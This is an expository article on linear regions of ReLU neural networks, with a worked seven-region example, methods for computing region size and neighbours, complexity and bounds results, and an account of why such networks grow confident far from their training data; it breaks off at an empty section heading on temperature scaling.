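# Linear regions of neural networks as measures of confidence and safety

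## What are linear regions, and what could they add to accuracy?

A linear region of a neural network is a set of inputs on which the network computes one and the same affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Networks with rectified linear units divide their whole input space into such regions. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, t): it passes a positive number t on unchanged and replaces anything else with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off. Everything else in the network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so the network follows a single linear formula for as long as no unit switches. The regions are polyhedra, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons, and the formula changes only at their walls. (Networks with smooth activation functions have no exact regions of this kind.)

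Much of the mathematical literature counts the regions. For example, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) treats the count as a measure of how complicated a function a network can represent. Other researchers use the regions for more practical purposes, and *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) lists error prediction, robustness and the detection of unfamiliar classes among them. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, cannot show whether the network's output for a particular input deserves trust. The idea behind these uses is that the size, shape and neighbors of the region around the input might help show this.

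### What a test-set accuracy leaves open

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. It is a single average for all inputs. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the example of a radiology triage tool, where each scan needs a separate decision about whether to rely on the network's answer or send the scan to a human reader. A network that is right on 95% of test images may be right on nearly all the common ones and hardly any of a rare kind, and the 95% doesn't indicate which kind the next image is.

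The same gap between averages and individuals appears in statistics. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using a range that is right 95% of the time overall. The range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Barber and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can guarantee this accuracy for each patient separately without assumptions about the data, because the outcome could change abruptly at exactly the input in question. The proofs concern numerical ranges, but a score that rates single classifications faces much the same obstacle. It has to rest on some assumption, such as that nearby inputs tend to share a label, which may be false.

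High test accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of input, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data. Inputs from another source are called out-of-distribution. Examples are a scan from a different hospital's machine and a picture of an object that belongs to none of the classes. Networks with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too, a tendency that researchers call "accuracy on the line", but this does not always hold. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the mix of labels from each data source changes, and uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. Over five training runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy on shifted data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility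 in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training procedure can return many models that have equally strong test results but behave very differently in deployment. It found this problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

### Four questions about a prediction

A user deciding whether to trust a prediction may want to know whether the answer is right, whether the stated confidence is calibrated, whether the input is familiar, or whether a small change to the input would alter the answer. These four questions are easy to confuse, and a score that is good for answering one can be useless for another.

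The stated confidence comes from the last layer. A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers z_1, …, z_K, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax produces. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98.

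Researchers usually measure how well a score picks out wrong answers by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Softmax confidence is a simple score of this kind, with low values treated as the warning sign, and Kalita and Singh note that it is hard to beat.

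Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A network is calibrated if 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. A poor classifier can be calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives the example of a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequencies of the classes. This model is calibrated but no more accurate than chance. Better accuracy also doesn't always bring better calibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A ConvNeXt network with 86.2% accuracy had an error of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an error of 0.038.

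Familiarity also differs from confidence, because a network can give a confident output for an unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier for cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, an ordinary photograph with two objects in it may get low confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. When they tested it on dogs, a score that measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

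One network can be better than another at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but worse at recognizing its own mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared an image network trained in the standard way with one trained using CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix network was better at telling handwritten digits from the kind of photographs in its training set, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes.

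Stability is the question closest to linear regions. A prediction is stable if small changes to the input do not alter it, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and computed a consistency score from whether the label stayed the same and how much the confidence varied. On clean images, this score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks they tried. They suggest this is because a change can flip the label only if the original gap between the two largest logits is at most √2 times the length of the shift in the logits. Flips therefore depend on the gap, which the softmax output already reflects, and on the size of the shift. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

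The check did help with adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. At a small attack strength, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. A large linear region is also a kind of stability, so the negative result on clean images is a reason to be cautious about any score that treats a large region as a sign of a correct answer.

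### From on/off states to an affine map

The formula inside a region follows from the weights, and Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set it out layer by layer. Let W_k be the weight matrix of layer k and b_k its vector of offsets. Write f_k for the values in layer k before the ReLU and g_k for the values after it, starting from the input, g_0 = x. Then

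f_k = W_k g_(k−1) + b_k  and  g_k = ReLU(f_k).

The last layer has no ReLU, and its values are the logits.

The ReLU is the only step that is not affine. For any one input, though, it does no more than multiply each value by 1 or by 0. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix S_k, with a 1 in the i-th place if unit i of layer k is on and a 0 if it is off. Then g_k = S_k f_k, and in a network with one hidden layer the logits are

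W_2 S_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 S_1 W_1) x + (W_2 S_1 b_1 + b_2).

This has the form V x + a. In a deeper network one repeats the step, beginning with V_1 = W_1 and a_1 = b_1:

V_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k V_k  and  a_(k+1) = W_(k+1) S_k a_k + b_(k+1).

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) observe in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that a single forward pass of the input gives V and a for every layer. Evaluating the formula therefore takes little more computation than the prediction itself.

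The activation pattern of an input is a list of bits showing whether each hidden unit is on or off. Inputs with the same pattern have the same matrices S_k, and hence the same V and a. All the inputs that share a pattern form one linear region.

The same calculation gives the region's shape. Unit i of layer k is on exactly when the i-th entry of V_k x + a_k is positive. While V_k and a_k stay fixed, this is a linear inequality in the input, so the inputs that satisfy it fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that turn the unit off lie on the other side. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. (V_k depends on the states of earlier units, but the first layer's inequalities fix S_1, which makes the second layer's inequalities valid, and so on through the network.) Half-spaces are convex, so regions are too, which means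 that a straight line between two inputs in the same region stays inside it.

### A network with seven regions

A network small enough to draw on paper shows all of this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units, and logits for two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

f_A = h1 + h3

f_B = h2 + 1

Three units that are each on or off could form eight patterns, but the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 2 cut the plane into only seven pieces. The pattern 001 is impossible because h3 is on only when x1 + x2 exceeds 2, which cannot happen if neither x1 nor x2 is positive. A unit whose input is exactly zero counts as off.

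| Pattern (h1 h2 h3) | Inputs in the region | f_A | f_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 | 1 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 0 | x2 + 1 |
| 110 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | x1 | x2 + 1 |
| 101 | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | 2x1 + x2 − 2 | 1 |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | x1 + x2 − 2 | x2 + 1 |
| 111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 2 | 2x1 + x2 − 2 | x2 + 1 |

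On region 111 every unit is on and S_1 is the identity matrix, so V = W_2 W_1, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The offset is a = (−2, 1), which gives f_A = 2x1 + x2 − 2 and f_B = x2 + 1. At the input (3, 3) the logits are 7 and 4, and the network predicts A with confidence 0.95. On region 000 every unit is off and S_1 is the zero matrix, so only the offsets of the output layer remain, f_A = 0 and f_B = 1. The network predicts B with the same confidence, 0.73, at (−1, −1) and (−1000, −1000).

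Region 110 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the other six regions are unbounded. Some of the half-spaces that define a region are redundant. In region 000, the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 2 follows from the other two, so the table omits it. Identifying redundant conditions is the main work in finding a region's neighbours. Researchers often compare patterns by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. The distance is 1 between 110 and 111, whose regions meet along the line x1 + x2 = 2, and 3 between 000 and 111.

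Two neighbouring patterns can also give the same affine function. Suppose that f_A were h1. The unit h3 would still switch at the line x1 + x2 = 2, but the switch would no longer affect the output, and 110 and 111 would both give f_A = x1 and f_B = x2 + 1. The network would have seven patterns and four affine functions. Hanin and Rolnick mention that this can also happen when an entire layer is off. They therefore keep the term "linear region" for a connected piece of input space on which the gradient does not jump, and call the set of inputs with one pattern an "activation region". *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) documents other definitions. Here "linear region" means the set of inputs with one activation pattern. The choice seldom changes the count much, since Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights most neighbouring patterns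 have different gradients.

### Why the boundaries of deeper units bend

The boundaries in the example are all straight lines because the three hidden units act directly on the inputs. A unit in a second hidden layer acts on the outputs of the first layer, so its boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's boundary.

Suppose a second layer contains the unit ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Its boundary is the set of inputs where h1 + h2 = 1. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, this is the slanting line x1 + x2 = 1. Where x2 is negative, h2 is zero and the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1. Where x1 is negative, h1 is zero and the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 1. These pieces form a single path that runs up along x1 = 1, turns at (1, 0), crosses to (0, 1) and then runs left along x2 = 1. The path cuts the regions 100, 110 and 010 in two, so the seven regions become ten.

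Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, the boundary of a deeper unit is flat inside each region of the layers before it and bends only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. The standard name for such a boundary is "bent hyperplane", although Gaines and Bi point out that it can cross itself or fall into separate parts. Their example is a network with three units in its first layer, which again give seven regions, and one unit in its second. The boundary of that last unit is a closed ring of six segments, and it splits six of the seven regions. However much the boundaries bend, each region of the full network is convex, because every unit contributes a single linear inequality inside it.

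### What a region could add

An input's region can help in rating predictions only if it holds information that the softmax output lacks. In the small network it does. The inputs (4, −1) and (5, −4) both have the logits f_A = 5 and f_B = 1, so any score that uses only the logits is the same for both, including the confidence of 0.98. But (4, −1) lies in region 101, where f_A = 2x1 + x2 − 2, and (5, −4) lies in region 100, where f_A = x1. If x1 falls by one, the lead of A over B shrinks from 4 to 2 at (4, −1), but only to 3 at (5, −4).

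Linear regions can be used to prove how stable an answer is. Within a region the network is a known affine function, so one can calculate how far the input can move before the answer changes. The regions alone don't show whether the answer is correct or the input is familiar, because the weights determine them without reference to a new input's true label or source. To assess correctness or familiarity, one has to add data, for instance by recording which regions the training examples fall in and whether the network classified them correctly, and then test by experiment whether this record predicts either one.

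There is some reason to expect that linear regions might help in judging accuracy. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes an experiment in which the affine functions along a line through input space were less alike after training on incorrect labels, so the regions reflect something about the training data. However, this finding is about whole networks and doesn't show whether a single prediction is correct. Calibration is even harder to get from regions. A polyhedron and an affine function don't contain the frequency of correct predictions, so deriving a calibrated probability from them requires counting right and wrong answers on held-out data, just as with softmax confidence.

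## How can the size, shape and neighbours of a region be computed?

Some properties of a linear region take much more computation to find than others. The activation pattern, the half-spaces that define the region and the distance to its nearest boundary take about one forward pass. Finding the region's actual faces requires solving a separate optimization problem for every hidden unit. Listing all the regions is infeasible for networks of practical size, and so is computing exact volumes when the input has many dimensions. A score meant to accompany every prediction therefore has to use the properties that are quick to compute or approximate the others.

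### What one forward pass gives

The layer-by-layer calculation expresses each hidden unit's value before the ReLU as an affine function of the input, v·x + a. The unit switches where this function is zero, which is a flat surface called a hyperplane. The distance from the input x to the hyperplane is

|v·x + a| / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The smallest of these distances over all the hidden units is the region distance, d_B, which is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary of its own region. Redundant half-spaces do no harm here. Their hyperplanes do not cut through the region, so they can't be closer to the input than the region's true boundary.

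In the network with seven regions, the input (3, 3) is at distance 3 from the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 and at distance 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 from the line x1 + x2 = 2, so its region distance is 2.83. For the input (−1, −1), the three distances are 1, 1 and 2.83. The last comes from a redundant condition and doesn't affect the region distance, which is 1.

### Which half-spaces are faces

Liu, Caglar and colleagues (2023) use linear programs to find which of a region's inequalities are redundant, in *Integrating geometries of ReLU feedforward neural networks*. A linear program maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it efficiently. To test the inequality a_i·x ≤ c_i, they remove it and maximize a_i·x subject to all the others. If the maximum is at most c_i, the other inequalities already enforce this one, so it is redundant. If the maximum is larger, the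 inequality excludes points that the others allow, so the region has a face on the hyperplane a_i·x = c_i.

In region 000, the test shows that x1 + x2 ≤ 2 is redundant, since the maximum of x1 + x2 without it is only 0. Without x1 ≤ 0, x1 has no maximum, because it can grow without limit as x2 falls, so the line x1 = 0 contains a face of the region. Gaines and Bi loosen the tested inequality by 1 instead of removing it, which keeps the maximum finite (for x1 ≤ 0 it is 1, still above 0) and reduces rounding errors.

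Linear programs can also measure a region's size. Liu and colleagues compute the Chebyshev radius, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region, by maximizing r subject to a_i·x + r‖a_i‖ ≤ c_i for every i. This radius is the largest region distance any input in the region can have. The triangle 110 has an area of 2 and a Chebyshev radius of 0.59.

The radius can be a poor substitute for volume. A rectangle of 1 by 100 has the same area as a square of 10 by 10, but their radii are 0.5 and 5. Gaines and Bi computed both radius and volume for the bounded regions of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the two were not closely correlated. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a region by its volume, eccentricity and number of boundaries, which distinguishes a long thin region from a compact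 one of equal volume.

### From one region to the next

Each face of a region borders one neighbour, and flipping the bit of the unit that switches at that face gives the neighbour's pattern. From 000, flipping the first bit gives 100 and flipping the second gives 010. Flipping the third gives 001, which no input has because the third unit's inequality is redundant.

A breadth-first search repeats this step until it has found every region. It starts from the pattern of any input and keeps a queue of patterns still to examine. For each pattern in the queue, the search

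- computes the region's inequalities from the weights,
- runs one linear program per hidden unit to find the true faces,
- flips the corresponding bits, one at a time, to get the neighbours, and
- adds to the queue any neighbour it has not met before.

Gaines and Bi also record which regions share a face. This gives the connectivity graph, which has one node per region and an edge between each pair of neighbours. A region's degree is its number of neighbours. For the worked network, the search gives the following graph.

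| Region | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100, 010 | 2 |
| 100 | 000, 110, 101 | 3 |
| 010 | 000, 110, 011 | 3 |
| 110 | 100, 010, 111 | 3 |
| 101 | 100, 111 | 2 |
| 011 | 010, 111 | 2 |
| 111 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |

The patterns of neighbouring regions differ in one bit, but in a network with more than one hidden layer, two regions whose patterns differ in one bit need not be neighbours. Take a network with one input x, first-layer units u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(x + 10), and a second-layer unit u3 = ReLU(2u1 − u2 + 9). As x increases, the pattern changes from 001 to 011, 010, 110 and then 111. The patterns 011 and 111 differ only in the first bit, but three boundaries separate their regions, because u3 turns off, u1 turns on, and u3 turns on again. For this reason, Gaines and Bi prefer the length of the shortest path in the graph to the Hamming distance for measuring how far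 apart two regions are. At one point they define the graph's edges by a one-bit difference, but their search tests each face and so avoids the mistake.

A search can also stop before it has enumerated every region. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) do this to explain why a network chose one action and not another. They start from the input's region and move outward only until they reach a region where the network makes the alternative choice. They stop there because full enumeration is infeasible even for small networks.

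### Cutting edges instead of regions

Another way to find the regions is to add the units one by one and split the existing regions along each new unit's boundary. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that doing this region by region repeats a lot of work. In d dimensions, 2^(d−1) regions typically meet along each edge, so a method that treats them separately finds the same crossing point on that edge 2^(d−1) times.

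Berzins's method stores only the corners and edges. For each new unit, it evaluates the network at every corner and looks for edges where the unit's value is positive at one end and negative at the other. The value changes linearly along an edge, so interpolation gives the point where it is zero, which becomes a new corner. The method then adds an edge between each pair of new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

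For example, the unit ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which turned the seven regions into ten, splits the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its value before the ReLU is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other two corners, so it changes sign halfway along each of the two sides that meet at (0, 0). The new corners are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the line between them divides the triangle in two.

The method's running time is, in principle, proportional to the number of corners. It can handle millions of cells in seconds on a graphics processor. For two inputs, it was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, an earlier program that cuts up regions and runs on the main processor. However, it works only inside a bounded box, and Berzins calls it impractical for more than eight input dimensions, even for small networks, because the number of pieces grows too quickly.

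### Why nobody can list all the regions

The number of regions becomes unmanageable even for very small networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts regions exactly within a bounded set of inputs, using an optimization problem with a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each unit. Berzins notes that an MNIST network with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden units had on the order of ten million regions after training, and that counting them took tens of hours on a server.

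Probably no algorithm can count linear regions quickly for every network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a linear region that they found in the literature. A fast method for exact counting would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

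The result concerns the worst case. For a single hidden layer with n units and weights in general position, a simple formula gives the number of regions:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With three units and two inputs, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The hard one-layer cases are those with special weights, for instance where many hyperplanes meet in the same place.

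Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman also prove that even a very rough estimate of the number of regions is hard to compute for networks with two or more hidden layers. Their proof covers definitions of a region based on the function that the network computes, but not those based on activation patterns. Testing whether any input has a given activation pattern takes only polynomial time, so a search can move between neighbouring regions even when the graph of all regions is far too big to compute.

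The number of inputs matters most when listing a network's regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and shows that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of width n has at most on the order of n^(kd) regions. If k and d are small and fixed, this bound is polynomial in the width. For an image with 784 pixels, the exponent is at least 784, so the bound is of no practical help.

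### The average number of neighbours

The regions are too numerous to list, but Gaines and Bi prove that they have at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the input dimension. This holds for fully connected ReLU networks of any width and depth, for all but exceptional choices of weights. In the worked network, the neighbour counts of the seven regions add up to 18, an average of 2.57, which is below the bound of 4. An earlier paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023), proved a looser bound of 3d − 1, and only for networks with one hidden layer or two inputs.

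The proof counts pieces of every dimension. Call the network's whole arrangement of regions, faces, edges and corners C, and let N_k(C) be the number of its k-dimensional pieces. The regions are the d-dimensional pieces and the faces are the (d−1)-dimensional ones. Each face lies between exactly two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2N_(d−1)(C) / N_d(C). The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that

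N_(d−1)(C) ≤ d · N_d(C).

Now pick a unit in the last hidden layer, call its boundary B, and let C − B be the arrangement without that unit. The counting lemma relates the two arrangements:

N_k(C) = N_k(C − B) + N_k(B) + N_(k−1)(B).

The first term counts the pieces that were there before. The second counts the new pieces that lie within B. The third accounts for the old pieces that B cuts in two. Each cut adds one piece and is itself a piece of B with one dimension fewer.

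The extra unit in the worked network is again a check. Without it, the network has seven regions, nine faces and three corners. The unit's boundary has three straight pieces joined at two bends. The lemma gives 7 + 0 + 3 = 10 regions and 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 faces, so the average number of neighbours rises to 28/10 = 2.8.

The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of units and the number of dimensions. Suppose the claim holds for arrangements with one unit fewer. Then it applies to C − B, and

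N_(d−1)(C − B) ≤ d · N_d(C − B).

It also applies to B, because the other units' boundaries divide B into pieces in the same way, with one dimension fewer:

N_(d−2)(B) ≤ (d − 1) · N_(d−1)(B).

Putting both inequalities into the lemma for k = d − 1 gives

N_(d−1)(C) ≤ d · N_d(C − B) + N_(d−1)(B) + (d − 1) · N_(d−1)(B) = d · [N_d(C − B) + N_(d−1)(B)].

By the lemma for k = d, the bracket is N_d(C), which proves the claim. The induction has two base cases: with one input, every region is an interval with at most two ends, and with one unit, there are two regions with one neighbour each. Mathematicians had known the result for flat hyperplanes since 1991. The new argument extends it to deep networks because it only counts pieces and does not require B to be flat as a whole.

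Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least d neighbours, or at least n_1 if the first hidden layer has n_1 units and n_1 is smaller than d. Adding units to the last layer, or in a new layer after it, always raises the average number of neighbours. They prove that this average approaches 2d as the layer gets wider in networks with one hidden layer, and they observe the same trend in deeper networks without proving it. If the trend holds generally, the average will be close to 2d for large networks whatever they have learned. It would then be of little use for comparing them, and any useful information would have to come from differences between regions.

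### The longest path between regions

The diameter of the connectivity graph is the number of faces one must cross to get between the two regions furthest apart. Gaines and Bi prove that the diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units each. This bound does not depend on the input dimension, although the number of regions grows exponentially with that dimension.

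A straight path crosses each of the m first-layer hyperplanes at most once, so it passes through at most m + 1 of the first layer's regions. Inside each region, the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the path needs to cross each one at most once. Two layers therefore require at most about (m + 1)² crossings, and each further layer multiplies that number by at most m + 1.

The diameter also has a lower bound. A region has at most n neighbours, one for each hidden unit, so at most roughly n^D regions lie within D steps of it. If the network has N regions, the diameter must therefore be at least of the order of ln N / ln n.

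### The ReLU transition graph

Dhayalkar (2025), in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, studied the same graph under another name and made stronger claims about it, some of which are wrong. For example, Dhayalkar states that the VC-dimension, a standard measure of a model's capacity, never exceeds the diameter of the graph. The VC-dimension is the largest number of points that networks of a given architecture can label in every possible way. A network with two inputs and a single hidden unit has two regions, so its graph has diameter 1. But with suitable weights it can divide the plane along any straight line, and straight lines can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, so the VC-dimension is at least 3.

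The proof of a bound on the number of regions also relies on the false claim that a power of a sum is at most the sum of the powers. For example, (1 + 3)² = 16, which is larger than 1² + 3² = 10.

The accompanying experiments, on grids of points in two dimensions, could not reveal such problems. Dhayalkar checked that patterns one bit apart belong to neighbouring regions by linking every pair of patterns one bit apart and then confirming that the pairs were linked. He checked the claim about the VC-dimension by replacing the VC-dimension with the number of different patterns among ten random inputs.

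A follow-up paper, *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (Dhayalkar, 2025), claims that the graphs of wide, randomly initialized networks are expanders. In an expander, the number of edges leaving any set of up to half the nodes is at least a fixed fraction of the number of nodes in the set. This is false for a single layer with two inputs. In that case, n lines in general position make about n²/2 regions, but each line accounts for only n edges of the graph. If a line has a fair share of the regions on each side, only n edges connect the two sides, so the ratio of these edges to the regions on either side shrinks toward zero as n grows. Dhayalkar tested random sets of only ten regions. Regions picked at random are seldom neighbours, so the measured ratio, 3.3 on average, is close to the average number of neighbours per region, which can't exceed 4 in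 two dimensions.

### What enumeration found in trained networks

Gaines and Bi tested their theorems by listing every region of small networks. They trained the networks to separate three clusters of random points in two to five dimensions, with one to four hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 units, and repeated each combination five times. The table shows averages for the networks with 16 units per layer.

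| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Average neighbours (bound) | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 137 | 3.74 (4) | 19 |
| 2 | 2 | 541 | 3.87 (4) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,128 | 3.94 (4) | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 6,885 | 9.02 (10) | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 269,000 | 9.61 (10) | 43 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.03 million | 9.80 (10) | 71 |

The average number of neighbours quickly approaches the bound. With four hidden layers, going from two inputs to five multiplies the number of regions by more than 2,000, but the diameter stays similar. It is far below the bound of 17^4, or 83,521. The diameters are midpoints between computed upper and lower limits, and some are too high. With one hidden layer of 16 units, a straight line between any two regions crosses at most 16 boundaries, so the true diameter cannot be 19 or 23.

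They then examined where training data lies among the regions, using three real datasets. One network took the eight raw features of the California Housing dataset as input and predicted house prices using a single hidden layer of 128 units. For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they analysed only the last part of the network. Its input was a hidden layer with 5 values for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, instead of the pixels. The classifiers' test accuracies were 90% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

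The search found all the regions for MNIST, but Gaines and Bi stopped it at 8 million regions for the other two datasets. They then drew 10,000 training points at random from each dataset and added any missing region that contained one of these points.

In all three networks, regions that held training data tended to have more neighbours than other regions. They typically had more than 2d neighbours, which is the upper limit for the average over all regions. In the MNIST network, regions with many neighbours became more common around the data during training. Gaines and Bi say that they cannot yet fully explain the effect. Region size might explain part of it, since a data point is more likely to fall in a large region, and large regions may have more faces.

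The comparison has some weaknesses. By the formula for one hidden layer, the housing network should have about 1.5 trillion regions, so the search covered roughly one in 190,000. The regions it found were also not a random sample, because a breadth-first search finds those closest to its starting point first. In the two image networks, the hidden layer that served as input comes after a ReLU and never has negative values. Some of the regions without data therefore lie entirely among negative values, where no image can fall.

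Gaines and Bi related the number of neighbours to the presence of training data, but not to whether the network's answers were correct. A high count might be a sign that an input is familiar, but they did not test this on new inputs.

Gaines and Bi also looked at which regions are unbounded, meaning that they extend infinitely in some direction. In the two classification networks, a higher proportion of the regions containing data were unbounded than of all regions. In the housing network, which predicts a number, the proportion was lower. They suggest that a classifier may concentrate its boundaries between the classes it has to separate, leaving much of the data in the outer regions. A regression network has to fit the values at the data points, so more of its boundaries may lie around them.

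## Why are ReLU networks confident far from their training data?

A ReLU network's confidence in its prediction eventually approaches 100% along almost any straight path away from the training data. The path eventually enters an unbounded linear region and never leaves it. Within that region the logits are an affine function of the input, so the gap between the largest logit and the others usually grows in proportion to the distance. Hein and colleagues proved this under a mild condition on the weights, and their proof also covers leaky ReLU units, convolutional layers and max pooling. They consider low confidence far from the data a minimal requirement for any classifier. For example, a medical system that receives a meaningless input should pass it to a doctor.

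### Every ray ends in one region

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, each of which is convex. For any input x other than the origin, the points sx move out along a ray from the origin as the number s grows.

A ray passes through each linear region at most once, because the regions are convex. A convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains the whole segment between them, so the ray can't leave the region and come back. If there are R regions, the ray therefore changes region at most R − 1 times, and from some point on it stays in one region, which must be unbounded. The same is true of a ray that starts at a training image instead of the origin.

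In the network with seven regions, the ray through (3, 1) starts at the origin, crosses the triangle 110 and leaves it at the point (1.5, 0.5), where s = 0.5. It then stays in region 111 for all larger s.

### Why the confidence tends to 1

On the last region the logits are V z + a for every input z. Let v_k be the k-th row of V. At the point sx, the logit of class k is

s (v_k·x) + a_k,

which is a straight line in s with slope v_k·x. If k is the class with the steepest slope, its softmax probability is

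p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[s (v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j])),

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. As long as no other class has the same slope, every bracket grows without limit, every exponential shrinks to zero, and p_k tends to 1.

Two classes tie only if (v_k − v_j)·x = 0. When the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all these inputs together have no volume either. If two rows are identical, the two classes tie everywhere in the region, so the theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows. Under that assumption, for any chosen level below 1, almost every input x has some multiple on which the confidence exceeds that level.

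On region 111 of the small network, the logits are f_A = 2x1 + x2 − 2 and f_B = x2 + 1. At the point s(3, 1), they equal 7s − 2 and s + 1, so A leads by 6s − 3. The confidence in A is 0.5 at s = 0.5, 0.953 at s = 1 and 0.9999 at s = 2. This calculation doesn't use the training data, so the confidence rises whether or not any examples lie in that direction.

The theorem gives no fixed distance at which the confidence becomes high. The ray s·(0.01, 1) also ends in region 111, but A's lead there is only 0.02s − 3. B stays ahead until s = 150, and the confidence in A reaches 0.95 only at about s = 300.

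The same network contains both kinds of exception. One is region 000, a quarter of the plane, where both rows of V are zero and the confidence in B stays at 0.731. The other is the single direction (0, 1), which eventually stays in region 011. There f_A = s − 2 and f_B = s + 1, so f_B exceeds f_A by 3 however large s gets, and the confidence stays at 0.953.

Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output was constant. A network with identical rows on all its unbounded regions would avoid the problem, but they knew of no way to train one.

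### Why a temperature does not help

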